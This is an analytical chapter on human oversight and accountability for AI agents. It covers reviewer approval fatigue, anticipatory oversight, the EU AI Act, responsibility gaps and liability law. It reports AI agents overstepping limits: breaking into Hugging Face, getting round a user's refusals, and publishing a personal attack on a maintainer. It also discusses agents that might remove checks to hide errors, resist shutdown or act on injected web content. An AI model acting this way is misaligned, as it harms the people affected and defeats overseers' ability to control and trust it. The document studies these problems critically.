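*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drift towards approval in code review. The study followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to open-source projects. Their approval rate rose from 27.9 per cent in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4 per cent in the last tenth. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

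Yu and colleagues suspect the cause is habit more than justified trust, because reviewers also wrote 22 per cent fewer comments on the code. But better code would also attract fewer comments, and they had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved.

Knowing about the dangers of agents does not seem to make developers check agents' actions more carefully. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent said this. So did 70 per cent of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, compared with 43 per cent of those who did not. The gap remained after they adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. The respondents were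 volunteers reporting their own behaviour, so the exact percentages matter less than the lack of any sign that developers who knew of such problems checked more.

One problem with human approval is that requests can leave out information users need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the request contained too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

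Even refusing an agent's requests may not enforce the limit a person intends. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) turned down several requests, and the agent carried on another way. The practitioner could not tell whether it still stayed within the limit they had meant to set.

### Whether reviewers catch harmful actions

The most direct test is an experiment that Anthropic reported in August. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (Nothing dangerous ran.)

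The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. They caught about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

Anthropic was using these figures to promote auto mode, and the testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment. People probably do better with their own company's database. But they would have to do far better for step-by-step approval to be a dependable safeguard, and the commands in the test were supposed to be obvious.

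The automated check missed only six of the commands that the testers caught. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone, so reviewers in this state add almost no protection.

Auto mode is still not good enough by itself. In an earlier evaluation, it missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks each action, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

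In a laboratory study, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied tests did not reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such faults. In 79 per cent of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. The study concerned faulty code rather than harmful actions, but it suggests that 30 seconds is probably too short to catch anything subtle. A visible failure made participants more attentive only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

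### Asking better questions, less often

Reviewers approve fewer unsafe actions when they can see more information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested requests in which the action was allowed on its own but completed a forbidden sequence. With a conventional request, participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe actions. They approved 39 when shown a chronological log of what the agent had already done, and 29 when shown a display built around the action's consequences. The difference between 39 and 29 could easily be due to chance. Approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7 per cent with the conventional request to 85.8 per cent with the consequences display.

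This is encouraging because permission checks on single requests miss this kind of harm. But people with the best display still approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions, even though they had not already reviewed dozens of requests that afternoon.

Several coding agents now request approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents that run freely inside a sandbox and interrupt the user only when an action would cross its boundary. The software that determines when to request approval then matters as much as the person who responds. In simulations for *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an attacker who split a payment into small pieces succeeded every time, because the policy allowed small payments without approval. A limit on the total stopped the attack completely.

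Security engineers anticipated many of the problems with human approval. One of the five principles in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* is that designers should expect people to misunderstand permission requests. Requiring a person to approve every action was always a weak safeguard, and agents have mainly increased the number of requests.

### Control without step-by-step approval

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different standard in 2018, called meaningful human control. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, explain its two conditions:

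- Tracking: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. If those reasons were different, the system would behave differently.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

Neither condition refers to approval. Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles email for the head of a research group, dozens of messages an hour. It declines meetings when her diary is full. Each refusal is reasonable, but over a week most go to students, who tend to ask at short notice. The head considers mentoring a central part of her job and would object to the pattern if she saw it.

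Approving each refusal would not have helped her, because each one looks fine. If she instead tells the agent to put students first and its refusals shift accordingly, the agent tracks a reason she cares about, even though she hasn't approved any messages. Somebody who clicks "approve" 97 times in 100 without reading has very little control in this sense. Naming that person as the supervisor and blaming them afterwards would not satisfy the tracing condition.

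The standard is hard to verify because tracking depends on what the agent would do if someone's reasons were different, and a log records only what it did. The head of the group could run the same week of email twice, with and without the instruction about students, and compare the refusals. But that would test only one of her many reasons, some of which she has never put into words, and the agent may behave differently in a test.

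Tracing is no easier to check. A company can ask the responsible person whether they understand the agent, but the confident participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues show that the answer may be poor evidence of understanding. Meaningful human control therefore seems more useful as a goal for designers than as something an assessor could certify.

### Deciding beforehand when to intervene

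Baum and colleagues propose anticipatory oversight as a practical way to meet the tracking condition. Before the agent starts, the person in charge writes a document stating what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which broader considerations should guide it, and what should make it stop and hand over to a person. The agent then works within these terms. Afterwards the person looks for patterns across many actions, revises the document and starts again.

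Reviewing a week's refusals in one sitting uses human attention better than answering a stream of requests. Patterns such as the neglected students become visible only in aggregate. Baum and colleagues would still allow intervention during the work, and the document specifies in advance when it should happen.

Cases nobody foresaw are a harder test. Suppose the head of the research group tells the agent to refer legal threats and any request for unpublished work to a human. A student then writes to ask for an earlier meeting, mentioning in passing that he has hardly slept for weeks and is thinking of leaving. Neither trigger covers this message, so the agent politely offers the next free slot, in three weeks.

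A general instruction to hand over anything unusual or serious might catch the message, but only if the model recognises that it is serious. Baum and colleagues cite work by Kilov and others, who found that language models did well on tidy ethical examples but poorly at picking out what mattered morally in noisy ones. Such an instruction also makes the model's judgement the safeguard again. A hard limit outside the model would not help, because offering a meeting is allowed.

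The weekly review would probably catch it. The head of the group would see the message, call the student and add a trigger, which would help later students more than this one. So anticipatory oversight handles unforeseen cases mainly by learning from the first one. That is tolerable for a badly timed meeting if someone reads the log within days, but not for an action that does serious, permanent damage the first time.

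For such actions, the safer approach is to list what the agent may do and have it ask about everything else, which is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. However, an open-ended agent will ask often, which brings back the problem of tired reviewers.

This case also shows an advantage of step-by-step approval. A person who read the student's email carefully would have noticed the problem without needing a rule.

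Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an organisation could write the document and hold the reviews without changing anything, which would create only an illusion of control. They also think that current agents probably do not meet the scheme's technical requirements. They argue that if the scheme is necessary for effective oversight of high-risk agents, organisations should postpone using those agents until they meet the requirements.

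### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems or put them on the market, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its context. As appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
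- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output, in any particular situation
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use such a system, to assign this oversight to competent people. Whether a system is legally "high-risk" depends largely on its purpose. Many systems that screen job applicants are high-risk, but an agent that books flights normally would not be.

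Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, and to those built into products such as machinery from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the current consolidated text is a safer source for Article 14's dates than the 2024 version.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action, so an agent that works alone for hours does not automatically breach it. Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight is compatible with the article, and they match parts of their scheme to the abilities it lists. But setting limits and reading reports would not be enough, because the last two abilities require someone who can intervene while the system is running. A deployer that writes detailed terms for an agent might also modify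 it substantially enough to take on the provider's duties, but this is unsettled.

The duty to keep overseers aware of over-reliance looks like the weakest item on the list, because in Wu and colleagues' survey, the developers who knew most about what could go wrong were, if anything, quicker to approve.

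## Whether anyone can be held accountable for what agents do together

Suppose the other company's agent B read the page with the false account details, Nadia approved the payment, and her £540 went to the attacker. Her employer wants to know who should be held accountable for the loss.

### What accountability means

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), from research on public administration, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a court, an auditor or a manager, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

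The consequences can be informal, such as damage to a minister's reputation, but Bovens argues they must be possible. Otherwise the actor is only supplying information. Publishing records is not accountability either, because nobody in particular has to examine them.

People often use the word for three other things as well. The table separates them for Nadia's payment.

| Concept | Question about the £540 | Possible answer |
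|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Who has to explain the payment to someone who can judge them and impose consequences? | B's company, to Nadia's employer or a court |
| Moral responsibility | Who deserves blame? | The attacker, and perhaps nobody else |
| Liability | Who has to make good the loss? | One of the companies, possibly without being at fault |
| Traceability | Can investigators reconstruct how the payment happened? | Yes, if both companies kept full logs and share them |

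An insurer could refund the £540 without anyone explaining anything, and a perfect log is of little use if nobody has the standing to question B's company about it. Moral responsibility is usually the hardest of the four to establish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists causal influence as one condition for it, since it makes no sense to blame someone who could not have avoided an accident by acting differently. An older edition of the entry warns that people frequently confuse responsibility with liability, and people arguing about AI agents often do the same.

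### Many hands

The worry that computers erode accountability is decades older than AI agents. In a 1996 essay, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to it:

- Many hands: so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to say who should answer for it.
- Bugs: people treat software faults as a fact of life, so nobody answers for them.
- The computer as scapegoat: people blame the machine.
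- Ownership without liability: companies profit from software but disclaim the harm it does.

The University of Texas teaching case *therac 25*, from Ethics Unwrapped, illustrates these with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. All four could easily arise in a dispute over Nadia's payment.

Governments have the same trouble with many hands, and Bovens describes four ways a forum can deal with it. It can hold the organisation to account, or question the person at the top, who then questions the people below. It can also hold any member answerable for the whole, or judge each person by their own contribution. Bovens finds judging individual contributions morally the most satisfactory. But courts often hold the organisation to account instead, because they then don't have to work out which official did what.

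That first approach also suits AI agents well. B's company can answer for the payment even if nobody establishes which of B's sub-agents misread the page. Similarly, an article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) points out that inquests and tribunals have long dealt with accidents that have many causes, and that they distribute legal, if not moral, accountability.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

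In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a harder problem than the problem of many hands. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) explains the usual rule he started from, using the example of a car. People hold the driver responsible if the car works as specified and hits someone, and they hold the manufacturer responsible if the brakes fail because they were installed badly. A learning machine can work as specified and still do something that neither its operator nor its maker could predict. Matthias called this a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person seems to meet the conditions for responsibility.

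People who are harmed still tend to want someone to blame, and the nearest human is an easy target. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human who had little control over an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

Nadia is in this position. She had the power to refuse the payment, and the log shows that she approved it, but she couldn't tell from the message that the account was new. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands they were shown, and they would have been in the same position if the commands had been real. So a company that names a supervisor to close a responsibility gap may only create a crumple zone, unless the supervisor also gets the information and time to do the job.

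In 2022, Peter Königs replied to Matthias that responsibility gaps are not a real problem. Tibebu and Shemtaga class him as a deflationist, someone who thinks existing institutions can absorb any remaining uncertainty. His view is convincing about compensation, because an insurer can pay for a house destroyed by a storm even though nobody is to blame.

The case for insurance is weaker when it comes to preventing the next loss. Bovens gives three purposes for accountability: letting citizens control those in office, preventing abuse of power, and making organisations learn from their mistakes. Insurance alone does little for any of them. B's company has less reason to find out why B trusted an unknown web page if it never has to explain this to anyone.

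The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident is a good test of how wide the accountability gap is. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, notes that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions and that no human chose the individual steps. But OpenAI had set the hacking task and relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben thinks saying the model "went rogue" misplaces accountability.

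This seems right. It may be impossible to say which agent's note on the message board led to the break-in, but once the companies had matched the stolen credentials, it was clear which organisation should answer for it. Before then, Hugging Face's problem was traceability. OpenAI still may not have faced accountability in Bovens's sense, since a company can publish a report about its own failure without answering to any forum.

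### A theorem about shared responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga want to settle the philosophical dispute with a proof. Their Accountability Incompleteness Theorem, from April 2026, concerns a group of people and AI agents that influence one another. It states that above a certain level of autonomy, no division of responsibility into individual shares satisfies all four of their conditions, which they call axioms. The theorem covers shared responsibility as well as attempts to find a single responsible party.

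| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Only members who affected the outcome can have a share | ρᵢ > 0 ⟹ CEᵢ > 0 |
| Foreseeability Bound | No member's share can exceed that member's foresight | ρᵢ ≤ κᵢ |
| Non-Vacuity | At least one member has a share of some minimum size | ρᵢ ≥ τ for some *i* |
| Completeness | The shares add up to the whole | Σρᵢ = 1 |

Here ρᵢ is member *i*'s share of responsibility for a type of outcome, and CEᵢ is the size of that member's causal effect on the outcome. Foresight, κᵢ, is the probability of the outcome given what the member does and knows. The minimum share, τ, can be arbitrarily small but must be above zero.

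The theorem also uses a measure of autonomy. An agent's executive autonomy is the probability that it does something its human supervisor would not approve. Its epistemic autonomy is the proportion of the uncertainty about its beliefs that would remain if we knew the supervisor's beliefs. Both run from 0 to 1, and their product is the agent's compound autonomy. Λ is the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in a loop of influence that also includes a person.

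The proof then takes five steps:

1. Find the smallest loop of influence that includes at least one person and one AI agent. Call the number of members *n*.
2. Choose an outcome that only members of this loop affect. By Attributability, nobody else can have a share.
3. To foresee this outcome, each member has to predict what an autonomous agent will do, so nobody's foresight exceeds 1 − Λ. By the Foreseeability Bound, nobody's share does either.
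4. The shares therefore add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ).
5. Completeness requires them to add up to 1. That is possible only if *n*(1 − Λ) ≥ 1, which is the same as Λ ≤ 1 − 1/*n*. Above this threshold, no division works.

The contradiction does not depend on Non-Vacuity, but it does require the loop. If AI agents only send drafts to officials and never see or adapt to what the officials then do, the theorem does not apply, however autonomous the agents are.

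### One person and two agents

Nadia's trip forms a loop if A briefs B, B sends flight options to Nadia, and her reactions go back to A. With three members, the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.667. Suppose that both agents have executive and epistemic autonomy of 0.9. Then:

- compound autonomy is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is above the threshold
- each share is at most 1 − 0.81 = 0.19
- the three shares add up to at most 3 × 0.19 = 0.57
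- at least 1 − 0.57 = 0.43 stays unassigned.

So 43 per cent of the responsibility belongs to nobody, and two of the three assigned shares belong to software. If only people and organisations can answer to a forum, Nadia's 19 per cent is all that anyone can be asked to account for.

In their introduction, Tibebu and Shemtaga describe agents that reallocate a hospital's ventilators against the physicians' protocol, and they say that nobody can satisfactorily answer for the patient who dies. But in their simplified model of such a hospital, Λ is 0.175, far below the threshold of 0.667. Their model of financial trading is also below it, at 0.621. They get a case above the threshold only by raising the trading agents' autonomy until Λ reaches 0.700, which leaves 10 per cent of the responsibility unassigned. They assumed all these autonomy values rather than measuring them.

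### Whether foresight should limit responsibility

The Foreseeability Bound treats the probability of an outcome as a ceiling on responsibility for it. It sounds reasonable because it seems unfair to blame people for things they could not have known, but the bound is a much stronger claim than that.

If someone puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger, the shooter foresees a one-in-six chance of firing the bullet. If the stranger dies, the axiom limits the shooter's share of responsibility to about 17 per cent and leaves 83 per cent unassigned, even though no AI or loop is involved. Almost everyone would hold the shooter fully responsible, because the shooter knew about the risk and had no right to take it. The same question of known and unjustified risk applies to a company that lets an agent make payments based on any web page it reads.

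The law sometimes imposes liability regardless of whether anyone could have foreseen the harm. The EU's no-fault liability for products, also called strict liability, is one example. Another is vicarious liability, under which an employer can owe compensation for harm that an employee causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Tibebu and Shemtaga trace their assumptions back to Roman tort law, but Leibo and colleagues point out that Roman law made slave owners liable for the acts of people they could not fully control.

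Someone defending the theorem could correctly say that these rules determine who pays, not who deserves blame. But the revolver example also counts against the axiom for moral responsibility. And on this defense the theorem would have little bearing on liability, although Tibebu and Shemtaga present it as covering both legal and ethical frameworks.

Completeness is also doubtful. Tibebu and Shemtaga support it partly with joint and several liability, under which a court can hold each defendant liable for all of a harm that several caused together. But if three defendants each owe the full £540, their shares add up to 300 per cent, though the victim collects the money only once. The rule ensures full compensation because it does not divide responsibility into portions.

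They also cite Bovens, but none of the seven elements in his definition involves shares. On his account, several actors can each answer fully for their own conduct: Nadia for approving the payment, her employer for the uninformative message, and B's company for letting B trust the page. Accountability is not a fixed quantity to be divided among them, so none has to be left over.

### Weak steps in the proof

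The proof has problems even if one accepts the axioms. Step 3 relies on a result about mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that a member's knowledge carries little information about what the loop will produce, and conclude that the member's foresight is at most 1 − Λ.

That does not follow, because people can foresee a likely outcome without any special information. Suppose A and B book trips in batches of 1,000, and in 95 batches out of 100 at least one payment goes to the wrong party. Everyone involved can predict with 95 per cent confidence that the next batch will include a misdirected payment. They may not know which payment it will be, and what they know about the agents' current beliefs may not improve the prediction. Yet if Λ is 0.81, the theorem limits their foresight to 19 per cent.

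The paper's appendix in fact contains a more careful bound, in a proof about pairs of agents:

κ ≤ *P*(outcome) + √(*I*/2)

Here *P*(outcome) is the base rate, or how likely the outcome is anyway, and *I* is the information that the member's knowledge and action provide about it. If *I* is zero, foresight can still be as high as the base rate, which is 0.95 in the example. The theorem needs its bound to hold for only one outcome, so someone could perhaps repair it for rare outcomes. But it would then apply only to those outcomes, and the revolver example shows that a low probability is not always an excuse.

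An outcome's probability also depends on how one describes it. A payment of £540 to this particular account was very unlikely, but a payment to some fraudster at some point was fairly likely. The theorem applies to types of outcome, and the analyst chooses how to group outcomes into types. That choice can determine whether anyone counts as having had enough foresight.

Step 2 has a different flaw. The appendix argues that people outside the loop have no effect on the chosen outcome, because changing what outsiders do would not change the rules the loop's members follow. But an outsider can change the outcome by changing what the members see. The attacker who wrote the false page is outside the loop of Nadia, A and B, but clearly affected the payment. So did the companies that built A and B and set their permissions, and a court would look at those companies first.

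### Strange results from the formula

The threshold, 1 − 1/*n*, rises with the size of the smallest loop. With six members it is about 0.833, so a group with Λ of 0.81 is now below it. Six shares of up to 0.19 can add up to 1.14, so six parties could share full responsibility where three could not.

This is believable if the newcomers are people who each check the payment and can answer for their check. But the formula gives the same credit for adding three AI agents as unpredictable as A and B. Nadia's employer could apparently fix its accountability problem by making the chain longer, though a longer chain should make the problem worse if Nissenbaum is right about many hands.

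Using the lowest autonomy in the loop is just as odd. Suppose A becomes easier to predict, so that its epistemic autonomy falls from 0.9 to 0.7. A's compound autonomy is now 0.63, so Λ is 0.63 and the three shares can add up to 1.11. According to the paper, a legitimate division of responsibility then exists for everything the loop does, even though B, which made the payment, is as unpredictable as before.

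This example also weakens the paper's most discouraging claim, that transparency and auditing cannot restore accountability. The claim holds only "at a fixed autonomy level", and the paper defines autonomy partly by how little can be inferred about the agent's beliefs from the supervisor's. A tool that showed Nadia what A believed would therefore reduce A's autonomy by definition, even if A kept all its permissions. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge this but describe it as reducing autonomy rather than improving oversight, a distinction that makes no difference to a company deciding whether to buy such a tool.

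Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 random systems, using its own formulas to calculate both the threshold and the unassigned share of responsibility. Unassigned responsibility appeared in exactly the systems above the threshold, but the result could hardly have been different, so it does not independently support the theorem. They say that the tests show only internal consistency and that the next step is to estimate autonomy in real deployments. In a further simulation with highly autonomous agents, only 6.9 per cent of systems were above the threshold when the minimum share was 0.01.

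A more modest claim, close to the one Matthias made, still holds. A forum that blames individuals only for what they could specifically foresee will sometimes find that nobody deserves much blame. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the impossibility disappears if the group as a whole can be held responsible, and they suggest working out how to assign responsibility to coalitions.

### When no available actor can answer

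*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) starts from Bovens's definition and argues, without mathematics, that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions contain no actor who could fill the role of answering to others. It calls this constitutive unaccountability. The paper compares being accountable to being a company director. Expertise alone doesn't make someone a director, because the position exists only through an institution's rules. Being accountable is likewise a status that institutions give to those they expect to explain themselves and face consequences.

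One study lists 20 conditions that prevent accountability, based on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals. Some are familiar, such as responsibility spread across a supply chain, or a formally responsible person who has no authority to intervene. Others are more specific to agents, such as their ability to start sub-agents faster than anyone can trace them.

They then applied the list to OpenClaw and found 17 of the 20 conditions. Much of the evidence comes from one incident. An OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. It had accounts on several sites under a human-seeming identity, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. It later posted an apology but kept submitting changes to other projects.

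The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, mainly in discussions that linked to the agent's blog rather than his own account of events. Nguyen and colleagues point out that research on social bots usually assumes a hidden operator who sets out to deceive. In this case, the human persona came from OpenClaw's default settings, which tell the agent that it is "becoming someone".

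The machine attracted the blame, and some of the sympathy, while the human stayed out of sight. This reverses the moral crumple zone, in which a human takes the blame for a machine.

The case clearly shows that accountability was missing, but it is weaker evidence that accountability was unachievable. If the website had required each agent's operator to register, the maintainer would have known whom to complain to. Nguyen and colleagues allow for this, since by "regardless of effort" they mean effort that leaves the arrangement as it is. They place their conditions on a scale from those that existing measures can fix to those that nothing can. Only the conditions at the far end are constitutive in the strong sense, and they concern capacities that AI systems lack, such as the capacity to experience punishment or remorse.

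All other software lacks those capacities too. At least three of the 17 conditions found in OpenClaw, including its lack of legal personhood, also apply to a spreadsheet, and nobody thinks spreadsheets make accountability impossible. One interviewee gave the obvious answer by comparing an AI system to a dog, whose owner is sued if it bites someone.

Accountability is difficult to assign when an agent has no owner. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running after its owner dies, and causes harm years later. They expect such cases to become common, and they think some agents may need a limited legal status so that a court has something to act against. For now, though, such an agent would depend on the companies that supply its servers, model and payment account. Those companies did not choose what the agent does, but they can stop it, and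 a forum could reasonably ask them why they had not.

### Sanctions that the agent does not feel

DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, makes a different argument, that accountability affects people's conduct before any harm occurs, because they know that what they do now may affect what others let them do later. Bovens observes the same of officials, many of whom adjust their policies because they expect a forum to judge them. An AI agent has no career or reputation to protect. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch the accountability asymmetry.

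His main example is an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation on a supercomputer. It could get the job to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or by removing the check that reports a problem. Either step would complete the task and hide evidence that the simulation was wrong. A scientist considering the same shortcut would know that a colleague might discover it and that this could damage her career. The agent may predict just as accurately that the shortcut will hide the error, but it would not have to bear the consequences of being discovered.

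Engineers can retrain the model or shut it down afterwards. DeBardeleben considers this engineering feedback rather than accountability, because it changes the system without having given it a stake in the decision. The distinction is fair, but it matters less than he suggests if training makes the model reliably avoid such shortcuts. A colleague who behaves well out of habit is no worse than one who does so out of fear. But nobody can yet count on training to work that well, which is also why institutions use sanctions on people.

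Deterrence has limits for humans too, because sanctions influence a decision only when the person making it can see that something is wrong. OpenAI's on-call staff had jobs and reputations at stake, but they let the test run continue because they did not understand what the agents were doing.

Future agents might have something to lose. Leibo and colleagues cite Salib and Goldstein, who argue that the threat of losing property could deter AI systems that have property rights. DeBardeleben accepts that agents might one day respond to penalties but doubts that this would make them safer, because an agent that wanted to keep its authority might hide its mistakes or resist being shut down. Leibo and colleagues themselves point out that a penalised agent could copy itself and return under a new name.

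The most natural objection to DeBardeleben is that the asymmetry has always existed. Nobody expects an autopilot to fear punishment, and the law holds its makers and users responsible. He partly agrees, but says liability has to lead to safeguards before the agent acts, because otherwise it only determines who pays afterwards.

That deterrent can still affect Nadia's payment, but only through the people who decided weeks earlier what the agents could do. If her employer expects to be held responsible for misdirected payments, it has a reason to make A's software hold any payment to a new account until someone checks it. B's company has a similar reason to stop B from taking account details from web pages. But neither company can foresee every trick, and a safeguard chosen in advance cannot react to a new one as a worried employee might.

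## Proposed ways to assign accountability

Suppose Marta lets her flatmate Leo keep his payslips in her online folder, and Leo shares the folder with a letting agency when he applies for a flat. The agency later tells its AI agent to delete old applicants' documents. That agent passes the job to a records firm's agent as "clear the old applicants' folders", and the records firm's agent passes it to a clean-up firm's agent as "empty these folders". The third agent deletes everything in Marta's folder, including her family photographs and business accounts.

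Marta has never dealt with any of the three firms. None of them wanted to delete her photographs, and each handover broadened the instruction only slightly. Proposals for deciding who should be accountable for a loss like hers fall into five main kinds.

| Proposal | Who answers, and to whom | On what evidence | With what consequence | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability whatever the machine's autonomy | The firm that made or used the agent, to a court | Proof of the harm and its cause, and of a defect or carelessness | Compensation | In force in California; starts in the EU on December 9 |
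| Duties by role | The firm or manager with the role, to a regulator or a board | Required documents and records | Fines or orders, if the duty is law | Partly in force |
| Shared responsibility | Several firms, to a court, an insurer or a new body | Proof against each firm, or an insurance claim | One firm may have to pay for all | Joint liability is old law; the rest is mostly on paper |
| Records | Whoever keeps the log, to investigators | The log itself | None without another rule | Ordinary logs are in use; private ones across firms are at the research stage |
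| Agents that give accounts | The agent, to a person or another agent | Its explanation and its log | Correction, new rules or reduced powers | On paper |

### Liability whatever the machine's autonomy

The simplest approach is to ignore the machine's autonomy and hold the firm behind it liable. A Canadian tribunal took this approach in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) summarises. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because its actual policy required him to apply before the flight.

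Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal disagreed, finding that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. It ordered the airline to pay Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees.

This ruling is sensible, but it settles less than its fame suggests, because the tribunal handles small claims and does not bind other courts. Moffatt was also a customer who relied on the airline's own website, while Marta is not anyone's customer and was not told anything.

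The California Legislature has since put the same idea into a statute, *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Its effective date is January 1, 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. If Marta sued in California, the law would cover all three firms, because each used an agent.

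Even with this argument forbidden, plaintiffs still have to prove every element of their claim, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee stressed. The committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the argument, and the law firm Baker Botts thinks courts would probably have rejected it anyway.

The enacted law explicitly lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, although two business groups had feared that the bill would stop them from presenting any evidence about an AI system. So each of Marta's three firms could blame the other two, and the clean-up firm could argue that nobody could have foreseen private photographs in a folder of old applications. Evidence on foreseeability can therefore bring back Andreas Matthias's responsibility gap, which arises when nobody could predict what a machine would do.

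Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), software is a product, the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and the manufacturer of a defective product is liable even if it was not at fault. According to the preamble, a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". A warning in the terms of service also doesn't make a defective product safe.

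Marta would have to show that the clean-up agent was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect. An agent that empties a shared folder without checking who owns the files probably fails that test. What she could recover depends on the kind of loss:

- The Directive covers the destruction of private data, so she could claim the cost of recovering her photographs. If she could restore them from a backup for free, she would not automatically have a material loss.
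- Compensation for their sentimental value depends on national law.
- Her business accounts are not covered. The European Union excludes data that people use for professional purposes, even if they also use it privately.
- If she loses a client because the accounts are gone, that is pure economic loss, which does not trigger liability under the Directive by itself.

It is also unclear whom she could sue. The Directive is aimed at makers, so she usually could not sue a letting agency under it for using somebody else's AI agent. The clean-up firm might argue that it sells a service rather than a product. That argument looks weak if customers can use the agent themselves, because software supplied over the internet counts as a product, but stronger if only the firm's own staff use it.

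The same limits apply to Nadia's £540, which is lost money rather than damage to a person, property or data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if it is not at fault, but not for money the agent loses. It adds that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear its agent's losses.

In May, the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the start date by a day, so the new product liability rules cover products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product. No court has yet applied the new rules to an AI agent.

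A separate EU directive on AI liability, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, might have filled some of the gaps. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wants the rules to cover testing and development too.

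Her demand addresses an omission in the existing Directive. The Directive compensates only people, not companies, so Hugging Face would have received nothing under it after OpenAI's agents broke in. It may also not apply to a model still in testing, which is probably not on the market. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes harm during testing as one of the questions that recent incidents have made more urgent.

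### Duties by role

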